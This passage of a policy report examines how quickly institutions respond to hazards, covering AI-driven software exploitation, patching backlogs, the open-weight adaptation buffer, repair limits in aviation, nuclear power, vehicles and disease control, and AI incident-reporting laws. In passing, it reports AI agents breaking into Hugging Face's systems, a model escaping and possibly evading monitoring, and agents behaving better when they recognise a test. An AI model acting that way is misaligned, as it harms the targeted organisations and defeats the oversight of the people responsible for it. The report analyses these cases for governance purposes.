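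Abbasi concludes that hiring more people cannot close the gap and that organisations need automatic repair, which is close to what Qualys sells. Verizon suggested the data might show a "speed of light", an upper limit on how fast people can make repairs when they have to assess, schedule and approve each change. A 60% rise in one year does not look much like a fixed limit, though the backlog grew faster.

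### What AI has changed so far

AI probably explains little of the change up to 2025. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Verizon's data end in October 2025, according to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), so they predate the models that worried governments in 2026.

An experiment that autumn showed how short the time to attack can now be. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix before the update containing it reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, up to 48 hours to turn such fixes into working attacks. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours,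 while Mozilla sends out Firefox updates once a week.

The result is closer to a minimum than to a typical time. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, and a similar effort against Google's Chrome browser failed. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also required a second flaw, which Mozilla fixed on 27 October.

In repair, AI has mainly helped software makers. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding such bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both more capable models and better techniques for directing them.

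Every fix still has to reach the machines that need it. Mozilla normally keeps the details of a bug private for several months after releasing the fix, to protect people who are slow to update. When software makers fix flaws faster, an organisation with thousands of machines and many suppliers has more to install. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) foresaw this in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) and urged organisations to get ready for fixes to decades of neglected problems. In October the project that maintains the core of the Linux operating system fixed more than a thousand flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). AI may therefore have made fixes faster to write but slower to install. Verizon's next annual report should show whether it has.

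### The adaptation buffer

A dangerous AI capability usually appears first in a few expensive models, whose developers can refuse or monitor users. Over time, others can reproduce it more cheaply. In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that trying to keep such a capability from ever spreading would require increasingly invasive controls and would still fail. She proposed treating the time before it spreads as an adaptation buffer, a limited period in which society can prepare. For example, operators of power or water systems could improve their security, and governments could plan how to recover from a large attack.

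Toner wants to lengthen the buffer at both ends. Developers can postpone its end by keeping their newest models private for a while. Better forecasts make it start earlier, because people can begin preparing before the capability exists.

The usual way to estimate the buffer is to measure how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones, which run only on a developer's own service. Developers cannot monitor how people use open-weight models. In October 2026, Barry of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at cyber tasks, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap across all abilities at about four months in May 2026.

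Other estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed models on cyber tasks are similar. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK's AI Security Institute, put the gap at four to seven months. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks and the higher one from simulated attacks on whole networks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been in a range of six to ten months. A 2026 study by Lyptus Research, covered by The Decoder, found a gap of 5.7 months. It also found that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. On those figures, when open-weight models catch up with a closed model, the best closed models can do tasks twice as long.

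Mythos Preview gave defenders a head start of about four months. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and let only selected defenders use it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that, like Mythos Preview, it could build complete attacks on its own. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's experiment on Firefox supports their judgement.

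Restricting Mythos Preview was worthwhile because it gave selected defenders a head start of a few months. By Anthropic's count, they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. In June the newsletter writer Tom Uren (2026) called the debate over the restriction moot because open-weight models were catching up so fast, and he was right that the restriction would not protect anyone for long.

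### Six months against 43 days

A buffer of six or seven months is more than four times Verizon's median repair time of 43 days, but those 43 days cover only the last stage of the work, installing the fix. Suppose defenders with early access need three months to find a flaw and the software's maker needs another month to write and release a fix (these figures are invented). A typical organisation would then finish installing it after nearly five and a half months, leaving less than three weeks of a six-month buffer. The slower half of organisations would finish later or not at all. In Qualys's data, 9% of cases remain open with little prospect of repair.

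Repair times are also measured one flaw at a time, whereas a new AI capability can expose thousands at once. Verizon measured its 43 days before the patch wave, and organisations may not be able to keep up that pace with many more fixes to install. Some preparations take longer than patching. A water company, for instance, may need years to replace its control equipment.

The open-weight gap is only a rough guide to when attackers gain a capability. Some attackers buy access to closed models from illegal resellers, so the buffer can be shorter for them. Better software for directing a model can also make an existing model more dangerous overnight, as Toner warned. High test scores do not show that a model could get through a well-defended company's network, because Epoch AI built its cyber index from about fifteen benchmarks that mostly measure whether a model can turn a flaw into a working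 attack, and AISI's simulated networks have no defenders fighting back.

The buffer also protects against a given level of capability only once. After it ends, attackers can move faster on every new flaw. GLM-5.3 needed 12 to 48 hours, so an organisation that takes 43 days to install a fix could be open to attack for about six weeks each time.

### The rise in attacks since September 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. The warning still looked premature on 3 November, when the NCSC published its annual review. Officials had evidence of a surge in newly found flaws but not of a matching rise in attacks.

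Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026), in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a post for the NCSC, reported attacks in several sectors by people using AI agents. The agency had seen "a marked rise" since September but gave no number, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. It attributed the rise largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3 in August, though the NCSC did not name a model.

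The agency also said that none of the weaknesses was new and that good security practice could prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. If so, most of the delay is in implementation. An earlier NCSC forecast had already said that by 2027 AI would "almost certainly" increase attacks on systems without the latest fixes. Remedies existed, but thousands of organisations had not yet applied them.

The finding covers only what the NCSC could see. The NCSC noted that current attack tools are easy to detect but future ones may not be, so its evidence could be missing a stealthier attacker who used an unknown flaw. Even preventable attacks can be hard to prevent, because a hospital may have to take a system out of use to update it, and an update can break other software. Defenders cannot simply hand this work to AI either. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026),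 the NCSC's David Chismon warns that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

Some security weaknesses, such as the forgotten access keys the NCSC mentioned, need a remedy other than a patch. Such keys can go unnoticed for years, but AI can find them in minutes. Repair statistics based on CISA's catalogue leave out weaknesses of this kind, so they probably understate how much ordinary security work is overdue.

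On 1 December the agency called on organisations to reassess their risk after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built. It advised them to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few organisations that now take 43 days to install fixes will manage to do it within hours. Connecting fewer systems is probably more realistic for them, and it also protects against flaws that nobody has reported yet.

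Some organisations already act sooner. Qualys found that in 2025 its customers fixed 12% of cases before CISA had listed the flaw. They used the same public information as everyone else to choose the flaws that attackers seemed most likely to exploit, and did not wait for confirmation. These early repairs rose by 30% from 2024, but their share fell from almost 17% because the total number of cases grew faster.

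## Limits on response time in engineering, public health and AI law

Most organisations decide for themselves how quickly to repair a software flaw. Aviation and nuclear regulators publish methods for calculating how long a fault may last, and carmakers design some systems to respond to faults within a fraction of a second. Public health officials have a target, measured in days, for dealing with outbreaks. Lawmakers have begun to set deadlines for AI, mostly for reporting incidents rather than fixing them.

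### Aviation: how long a defective aircraft may fly

When someone discovers a defect in an airliner in service, the regulator can ground every affected aircraft or let them keep flying while they await repair. Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases this choice on a calculation for large passenger aircraft.

The calculation starts from a target of no more than one fatal accident in 10 million flight hours due to the condition of the aircraft. Over a working life of 60,000 hours, this gives each aircraft a 0.6% chance of such an accident. EASA assigns three-quarters of that risk to the basic design and keeps the remaining quarter, 0.15%, for defects that come to light later. It assumes that ten such defects might arise during an aircraft's life, so each one may add 0.015%. The permitted time follows from a single division:

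permitted flight hours = 0.00015 ÷ (fatal accidents per flight hour due to the defect)

| Estimated accident rate due to the defect | Permitted flight hours | At 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 million hours | 3,750 | 15 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 1 in 2 million hours | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 150 | 3 weeks |
| Worse than 1 in 500,000 hours | None | Ground the aircraft |

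The size of the allowance is a judgement. EASA reasoned that flying an aircraft at ten times the normal risk for a tenth of its life would roughly double its lifetime risk, which might not be in the public interest. It thought an increase of about a third over the design risk would probably be acceptable.

Without the last row, the formula would permit extreme danger if it was brief. At one accident in 500,000 hours, the formula allows 75 hours of flying, but passengers on those flights would face twenty times the target risk. The defect would be twice as likely to kill them as all other causes of accidents combined. EASA therefore sees grounding as the only option beyond that point, except for specially authorised flights to bring empty aircraft home.

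EASA also limits the chance of an accident anywhere in the affected fleet to 10% during the repairs. If every aircraft used its full 0.015%, a fleet of about 670 would reach that limit, so airlines must repair larger fleets faster than the table suggests. But the permitted time is an average across the fleet, so some aircraft can fly longer than the table shows. The regulator must not make the average risk look smaller by counting aircraft known to be free of the defect.

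The result is only as accurate as the estimated accident rate. Under this formula, the FAA's forecast for the 737 MAX would have given about 17 months, or less than eight weeks if one crew in ten responded wrongly instead of one in a hundred. EASA tells engineers to use "reasonably cautious assumptions" and treats the result as a theoretical maximum. It does not want airlines to use the method to put off repairs they could make sooner without much expense or disruption.

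The repair times limit implementation lag. A separate rule limits part of detection lag by requiring a manufacturer to report a possible unsafe condition to EASA within 72 hours of identifying it. A grave and immediate hazard warrants a telephone call or something equally fast. The manufacturer then has 30 days to send its first findings and any measures it has taken or plans to take. EASA encourages a full analysis within three months but warns that a rushed one could miss the cause.

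The 72 hours do not start until the manufacturer recognises that the condition may be unsafe. If a company classed a dangerous fault as an annoyance, as GM did with its stalling cars, they would never start. The rule also sets no deadline for EASA to decide whether a condition is unsafe and likely to exist in other aircraft. Once EASA finds that it is, it must order a correction and state how long airlines have to comply.

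### Nuclear power: a limit on added risk

When a nuclear plant's backup pump or emergency generator is out of service, staff have a "completion time", set in the plant's licence, to restore it or take another specified step, such as shutting down the reactor. *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Regulatory Guide 1.177, 2011), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes how plants can justify changing these times. The NRC revised the guide in 2021.

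The main quantity in the guide is the extra chance of damage to the reactor core during one outage:

added probability = (yearly core damage frequency with the equipment out − normal yearly frequency) × length of the outage in years

The 2011 edition treats an added probability of core damage below one in a million as small. In an invented example, a plant's core damage frequency rises from 2 in 100,000 a year to 7 in 100,000 when one emergency generator is out of service, an increase of 5 in 100,000. Dividing one in a million by that increase gives 0.02 years, so the outage may last a little over seven days. A three-day repair would use about 40% of that limit, and a two-week repair would take nearly twice the limit.

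A plant must also keep the added chance of a large early release of radioactive material below one in ten million, and whichever limit gives the shorter time applies. For a one-off extension, the NRC may accept ten times as much added risk on both measures if the plant takes effective precautions, such as testing the other generator before starting work on the first. In the example, the core damage limit would then allow up to 73 days.

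A limit on each outage does not restrict how many outages a plant has. Ten outages a year at the limit would add 1 in 100,000 to the yearly risk, which is half the normal frequency in the example. The NRC therefore also checks how a permanent change affects the plant's yearly risk. It describes its thresholds as approximate and combines them with engineering judgement and operating experience.

The method works without a perfect risk model partly because it uses the difference between the frequencies with and without the equipment. The NRC notes that uncertainties tend to affect both frequencies in similar ways. If a model omits a type of accident that the generator could not prevent, both frequencies are too low by the same amount, and the difference is still correct. However, an error in estimating the generator's own importance does not cancel out.

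The guide also covers how often staff must test standby equipment, which helps limit detection lag. A generator that fails the day after a monthly test might go unnoticed for weeks. Decision lag is short because the licence already states what staff must do when the completion time runs out. Plants can also apply to base the completion time on the risk calculated when a fault arises, and the NRC has a standard safety evaluation for these applications.

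### Road vehicles: working backwards from the accident

Drivers and passengers may have less than a second between an electronic fault and a crash. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, therefore uses a fault-tolerant time interval. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, give the standard's definition as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. Mauser and Wagner (2024), in *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures*, describe how the car's response has to fit inside it:

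time to detect the fault + time to reach a safe state < fault-tolerant time interval

In an invented example, a car must respond to a steering fault within 200 milliseconds. It takes 80 milliseconds to detect the fault and 90 to switch to a backup, so it meets the limit. Passing the signal through one more control unit would add 40 milliseconds and put it over. Mauser and Wagner explain that this is why spreading a function over many units lengthens the response. Putting everything in one central computer shortens it, but a failure of that computer could disable several functions at once.

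*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (Schmid, Schraufstetter and colleagues, 2021) examines a BMW system for highly automated driving. When a component fails, the system must switch to a working backup within 200 milliseconds. At 130 kilometres an hour, the car travels about seven metres in that time.

A driver-assistance system can switch itself off because the driver is watching the road, but a highly automated car cannot safely do this because the person inside may be reading. BMW's system has a second set of sensors, brakes and steering so that the car can keep driving after a fault. The car then asks the driver to take over and slows down if the driver does not. Schmid and colleagues checked the switching logic by examining the possible states of a model of the system, and found failures that other analyses would have missed.

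The fault-tolerant time interval starts when the fault occurs, so a car that detects it slowly has less time left to react. In principle, the limit depends only on when harm could occur, not on how much time engineers would like. In practice, Jones and colleagues write, engineers rely on subjective judgement to decide when a hazardous event begins. They propose scoring the danger from 0 to 100, using factors such as distance, speed and visibility, and measuring how long after a fault the score crosses a threshold. This would make different engineers' answers more consistent, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

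### Disease control: the 7-1-7 target

The 7-1-7 target gives health officials seven days from the first case to detect an outbreak, one day from detection to notify the public health authorities, and seven days from notification to complete the early response (Global Health NOW, 2026). Officials who meet all three limits complete the early response within 15 days of the first case.

Results from Uganda show how hard the 7-1-7 target is to meet. *Implementing the 7-1-7 target to improve epidemic preparedness and response in Uganda* covers 42 outbreaks and other health events between October 2021 and December 2022.

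| Part of the target | Events that met it |
|---|---|
| Detection within 7 days | 22 of 42 (52%) |
| Notification within 1 day | 31 of 42 (74%) |
| Early response within 7 days | 19 of 42 (45%) |
| All three | 10 of 42 (24%) |

Notification was also the fastest stage during a 2025 whooping cough outbreak in Vanuatu's Tafea province. Officials took 26 days to detect the outbreak, one day to report it and 24 days to complete the early response, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge*. The total was 51 days, more than three times the target. Faster reporting could have saved at most one day, which the total alone would not show.

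The evidence from other countries is broader but less detailed. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026) draws on 1,680 outbreaks recorded between 2013 and 2025 in Cambodia, Liberia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia. It finds that no health system met the target every time. Global Health NOW describes eleven countries that used the target to stop outbreaks quickly, including El Salvador, where officials acted against a possible return of malaria in 2025. Those cases were selected as successes for a publication called "Epidemics That Didn't Happen", and some of the outbreaks might have stayed small without a fast response.

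The detection figures probably look better than they should, because they leave out outbreaks that nobody detects. Officials also work out the date of the first case afterwards and may miss earlier patients who never saw a doctor.

Unlike the limits in aviation and nuclear power, the 7-1-7 limits do not vary with the danger. Officials have the same seven days for a disease that spreads slowly as for one that doubles every two days. In a week, the faster disease's daily new cases grow about elevenfold. The fixed limits are easy to remember and need no risk estimate, which matters in a country with few laboratories. They help officials find and fix the slowest stage, and missing one does not oblige anyone to close a border or a market.

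### Reporting deadlines in AI law

AI laws in Europe and the United States now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The EU's AI Act sets them for high-risk systems. A voluntary code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 adds deadlines for the most capable general-purpose models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act set them for developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones.

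| Rule | What companies must report | Deadline | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days | The provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A death | 10 days | Same |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Other serious incidents | 15 days | Same |
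| EU code of practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| EU code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | A death | 10 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | Same |
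| California's SB 53 | An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the incident |
| California's SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days | Same |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |

Not all of these deadlines had taken effect by early December 2026. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems will matter little until December 2027, when the postponed rules for the first group of those systems start to apply. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets specific time limits for companies that sign it. Signatories also promise to provide updates at least every four weeks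 until they resolve an incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

These deadlines limit one stage of detection lag, the time between a company learning of an incident and the authorities learning of it. In Uganda and Vanuatu, this stage already worked best. AI companies may need the limit more than health officials do, because a company must report bad news about itself to a body that could penalise it. OpenAI, for example, took about three months to tell Australia about its agent's breach.

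A reporting deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident doesn't limit how long the company may take to notice it. Someone also has to decide whose awareness counts, because one team may not know what another has seen, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. A rule could start the deadline when any employee reports the problem internally, which would give managers a reason to pass such reports on quickly.

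Most of the rules also apply only after serious harm has happened. Aircraft manufacturers must report a defect that may lead to an unsafe condition, so EASA can learn of it before anyone is hurt. Under SB 53, by contrast, a developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without physically harming anyone, as far as is publicly known, so the break-in may have fallen outside that category.

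SB 53 covers some warning signs. Developers must report a model that deceives them to evade controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face incident might qualify, depending on what the agents did to avoid OpenAI's monitoring. The European code applies more clearly to the incident because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI disclosed its involvement two days after its security alert, within the code's five-day deadline.

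The one deadline on decision lag is in the AI Act, which requires a national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report about a high-risk system. These can include ordering a recall when the risk is serious. The provider must investigate without delay and correct the problem, but the Act doesn't set a number of days for the correction. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, so a company that wants to make such a change quickly has to report quickly.

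SB 53 and the RAISE Act give state officials no comparable deadline to act on a report. No one would miss a deadline if California received a report on the fifteenth day, filed it and did nothing more.

| Limit | Part of the lag it limits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft repair times | Implementation | How long a defect goes unrecognised, and how long the regulator takes to decide |
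| Nuclear completion times and testing intervals | Detection and implementation | Failures that occur between tests |
| Fault-tolerant time interval | Detection, decision and implementation together | Faults the designers did not foresee |
| 7-1-7 | Detection and the early response | The time needed to end the outbreak |
| AI reporting deadlines | Notification, the last stage of detection | Noticing the incident and correcting it, and in the United States the authorities' decision |

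### What AI governance would need for stricter limits

The older methods depend on an estimated hazard rate, a fault that someone or something can detect, a person who must act, and a safe state to return to. AI governance has each of these only in part.

Aviation and nuclear engineers can estimate hazard rates because they have decades of records on parts that change slowly. AI developers replace their models every few months, and nobody has a credible rate for catastrophes that have never happened. Companies can estimate rates for smaller failures by counting how often their agents attempt something forbidden. The NRC's use of differences in risk could also help, because a company may be able to measure how much a safeguard reduces successful attempts without knowing the total danger from its model.

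Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action once in 100,000 tasks and a monitoring program blocks nine in ten of those attempts. If the monitor fails, the rate of successful attempts rises from one to ten per million tasks. A company willing to accept an added 1% chance of a successful attempt could run about 1,100 more tasks before repairing the monitor or stopping the agents. At 10,000 tasks an hour, that would take just under seven minutes. These figures are invented, and in practice the measured rate of attempts would be too low if the model behaved better when it recognised a test. But even a rough calculation would be enough to show that a deadline in days was far too long.

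Companies can detect some AI faults quickly. When a model escaped in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. A car's diagnostic system, however, checks for failures that engineers have listed in advance, such as a sensor that stops responding. A biased hiring program keeps running normally, and someone has to compare its decisions across many applicants to find the bias. For faults like this, required testing at set intervals, as in nuclear plants, would work better than an alarm.

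The law generally makes a company responsible for reporting, but a company can miss a hazard that its own employees have seen. In a nuclear plant, the operators on duty know what to do when a completion time expires. An AI company could similarly name the person who must stop a run if its monitoring fails, and authorize them to do so without a meeting. Apart from the EU's seven-day rule, little in these laws obliges a government official to act by a set date. Liu's triggers, which are thresholds set in advance that oblige someone to act, are meant to fill this gap.

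A model that runs on its developer's own computers has a safe state, because the developer can stop it or restore an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But stopping a model can cause harm once hospitals or power companies depend on it. Shutting down a nuclear reactor also carries some risk, and the NRC allows plants to compare that risk with the risk of continuing to run. AI developers' customers could prepare for a shutdown by keeping an older system or a manual procedure ready, much as BMW's car has a second set of brakes.

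A limit on repair time would be unenforceable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. Before release, the developer still has a safe state, which is to keep the weights private. Any time limit for these models has to apply at that stage, for example as a minimum period of outside testing.

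## Defining response lag as a risk in AI governance

Engineers can set time limits for repairs because they know which hazard they are timing and what counts as fixing it. AI analysts are still working out such definitions for delays in governance. The MIT AI Risk Repository groups more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 categories. One of them, "governance failure", covers regulation and oversight that "fail to keep pace with AI development" and leave institutions unable to manage the risks.

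### An expert estimate of governance failure

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge the repository's 24 categories. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can change their answers after seeing the others'. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, and 155 claimed expertise in governance failure.

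For each risk, experts each spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was by 2030. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, a financial loss of at least $100 billion, or comparable damage, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure at about 14% if AI policy continued as before. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 14% to 17%, which also covers "competitive dynamics", the race among developers and states that accounts for the upper figure. If governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts, the experts' estimate for governance failure fell to between 5% and 10%.

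Governance failure was not among the five most severe risks, so its average severity was at most 3.44 out of 5, the score of the fifth. *Severity × Likelihood*, a page by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains that this average is the sum of each severity level multiplied by its probability. A risk that will certainly do harm at level 3 scores 3.0, and so does one with equal chances of levels 1 and 5. The average therefore gives little information about catastrophes, which is why the separate estimate matters.

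The 14% estimate warrants considerable caution. The experts specialise in AI risks and have no record of accurate forecasts, and worried people may have been more willing to take part. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America. The harm levels also group very different events together. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if out of work for a year, which would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole were flourishing. Forecasters in earlier tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but with a far stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths.

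The fall to below 10% is also hard to interpret for this category, because the milder scenario assumes that governments make sensible efforts, which already rules out much of what "governance failure" means.

According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, most established frameworks would classify a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action. The experts' estimate for governance failure exceeds that limit, but it does not show how much delay is intolerable, because the category covers bad governance as well as slow governance. A useless law would count as governance failure even if it passed quickly, and a law that took five years might not count if it was in place before the harm occurred.

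### Liu's three lags

Liu comes closer to defining a lag that an analyst can measure. The article is mainly about how robots that run on general AI models affect work. In a warehouse, robots might take over moving goods while people continue to pick and pack them. Employment statistics would show the same number of jobs even if the workers' tasks, pace and hours had changed, so authorities that wait for job losses would notice these changes late.

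Liu divides the delay into observational, institutional and distributive lag, each with its own clock.

| Liu's term | Clock starts | Clock stops | Nearest part of response lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational lag | Companies start using the robots | Authorities can reliably see where the robots are and how they change tasks | Detection |
| Institutional lag | Someone verifies a signal of harm | An institution makes a substantive response | Decision |
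| Distributive lag | Wages, hours or regional employment measurably change | Support reaches the workers or regions affected | Part of implementation |

Adding the three figures together can count the same months twice, because the periods they measure can overlap. Suppose, hypothetically, that wages fall in January 2027, officials verify the cause in July, the government sets up a fund in January 2028, and workers receive money in July 2028. The institutional lag is six months and the distributive lag is eighteen, but the eighteen months already include the six. Liu notes that the lags often occur in sequence but need not. Workers can wait years for support even when officials noticed the introduction of robots as it happened.

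Observational lag would be hard to end for now. Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure does not show which tasks the robots took over or whether they ran on general AI models. The system of standards China introduced for this kind of robot in 2026 does not set up regular reporting on its use. Liu would require large users and suppliers in the most affected sectors to report where the robots work, how many hours they run, which tasks they affect and what happens to the workforce.

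That reporting would also supply Liu's second measure, coverage, which is the share of deployments that authorities hear about. Without the coverage figure, a regulator could shorten its measured lag by receiving reports only from the companies that are easiest to deal with.

Liu's test does not count public statements as substantive responses, an exclusion that suits job losses better than fraud. In May 2025 the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) publicly warned that criminals had been using AI-generated voices to impersonate senior officials since April, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The warning fails Liu's test because it did not change any enforceable duty or pay anyone. But this kind of fraud works only if the victim believes the voice, so a warning may be the fastest way to reduce the harm.

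### Triggers and what they should oblige

Liu wants certain measurements to oblige authorities to act, so that reports do not simply pile up. In an illustrative pilot, a company uses mobile robots in several warehouses. Either of these conditions would start a review:

- The robots' operating hours rise by more than 20% within a year while workers' hours on the affected tasks fall by more than 10%.
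- One platform controls more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market.

Liu calls the thresholds illustrative and has no data to validate them. Requiring both changes in the first condition is sensible, because a drop in orders would usually reduce the robots' hours along with the workers'. But a company could cut workers' hours by 9% a year without ever triggering a review, and after three years it would have cut them by about a quarter. A threshold for changes over three years would close that gap.

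Crossing a threshold does not reveal the cause either. Bank of Korea research reported by the World Internet Conference found that employment among South Koreans aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries highly exposed to AI accounted for 268,000 of the lost jobs, while employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The bank could not separate the effect of AI from other influences, such as changes in how companies hire. A trigger based on youth employment should therefore start an investigation rather than automatic payments, which might go to people harmed by something other than AI.

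Liu's larger plan calls for more than a review once a sector crosses a threshold. Employers would have to warn workers in advance and help pay for retraining. Competition authorities would work faster if one platform had become too powerful. Special funds, financed by employers or by charges on the use of the technology, would support affected workers and regions.

Until regular reporting exists, Liu would rely on rough signs such as announcements of large projects, spending on autonomous systems and notices of job cuts. Liu argues that imperfect public thresholds are better than waiting until the disruption is obvious to everyone. That seems right if the first response costs little, because rough signs will produce more false alarms, and a charge on every company that announces a robot project would discourage useful projects.

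### Whether lag multiplies other risks

Liu calls lag a "risk multiplier", meaning that it determines whether anyone can detect and limit other harms before they become entrenched. Liu does not argue that lag always does more direct harm than job losses.

Response lag does act like a multiplier in that a slow response to a harmless technology adds no harm. But the size of the multiplier depends on the hazard as well as the institution, so no single multiplier applies to everything a regulator oversees. For the invented product in the earlier calculation of harm from delay, responding after eighteen months instead of six tripled the injuries when exposure stayed constant and multiplied them by seven when exposure doubled every six months.

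For some hazards, a longer response lag does not increase the harm. If a system could do all its damage within an hour, a government that responded in a week would prevent no more of it than one that responded in a year. To be useful, the government would have had to act before anyone released the system.

Competition among AI developers can make AI more dangerous and also lengthen the response lag. Saeri and colleagues note that competition gives developers an incentive to lobby governments for weaker regulation. If this lobbying slows the response, treating the hazard and the lag as independent would understate the danger.

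Liu's historical evidence is thin. In Weimar Germany, the number of unemployed people more than quadrupled in under three years, passing 6 million by early 1932, and Liu counts slow institutions among the causes of what followed. But Germany also had tight public finances, social conflict and a fragile political order, and Liu presents the case only as an illustration. A better test would compare countries that suffered similar shocks but responded at different speeds.

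The best practical reason to track lag separately is that the same slow institution may have to respond to many hazards. If one agency handles complaints about hiring software, medical chatbots and delivery robots, a shortage of inspectors makes all three more harmful. An analyst who studied each product alone might recommend three new safety rules and miss that the agency needed more staff.

### When capabilities change faster than responses

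Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express a common worry about lag as an inequality:

τ(capability) < τ(response)

The left side is the typical time between important changes to the AI systems in use. The right side is the time it takes to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place.

Suppose a company makes an important change to its agents every three months, and its safety team needs five months to assess each one (these figures are invented). If the team assesses one change at a time, the delay between a change and its completed assessment grows from five months for the first change to seven for the second, nine for the third and eleven for the fourth. If enough staff assess the changes in parallel, the delay stays at five months, and one or two unassessed changes are in use at any time.

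The inequality holds in both versions, but Sienicki and Sienicki explain that it does not show that safeguards fail. The company can hold back each change until the team has assessed it. Existing restrictions may also cover the change. For example, an agent with no connection to outside computers cannot break into them over the internet, even after it becomes better at hacking. The size of the changes matters too, since ten minor updates may need less attention than one new ability.

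They apply the same caution to the gap between AI's capabilities and society's means of controlling them. Protection may remain adequate for some time while the gap widens, and a narrowing gap may still be unsafe. They use the gap to organise questions and do not estimate its size, because capabilities and means of control have no common scale on which to subtract one from the other.

Hung and colleagues compare OpenAI's release dates with the pace of American bills. Their comparison satisfies the inequality but has the same limitation. A more useful figure would be the number of important changes in use that nobody has assessed. A company could count these changes, and an outside auditor could check the count.

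### Urgency, consequences and the risks of responding

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, sorts AI hazards by urgency and possible consequences. A hazard is more urgent when its harm is already frequent, spreads fast or leaves little time to intervene. Its consequences are more serious when the harm reaches many people, lasts long or is hard to reverse.

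| | Limited, correctable consequences | Widespread or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| More urgent | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test before release, and prepare ways to take over, go back to an earlier version or shut down |
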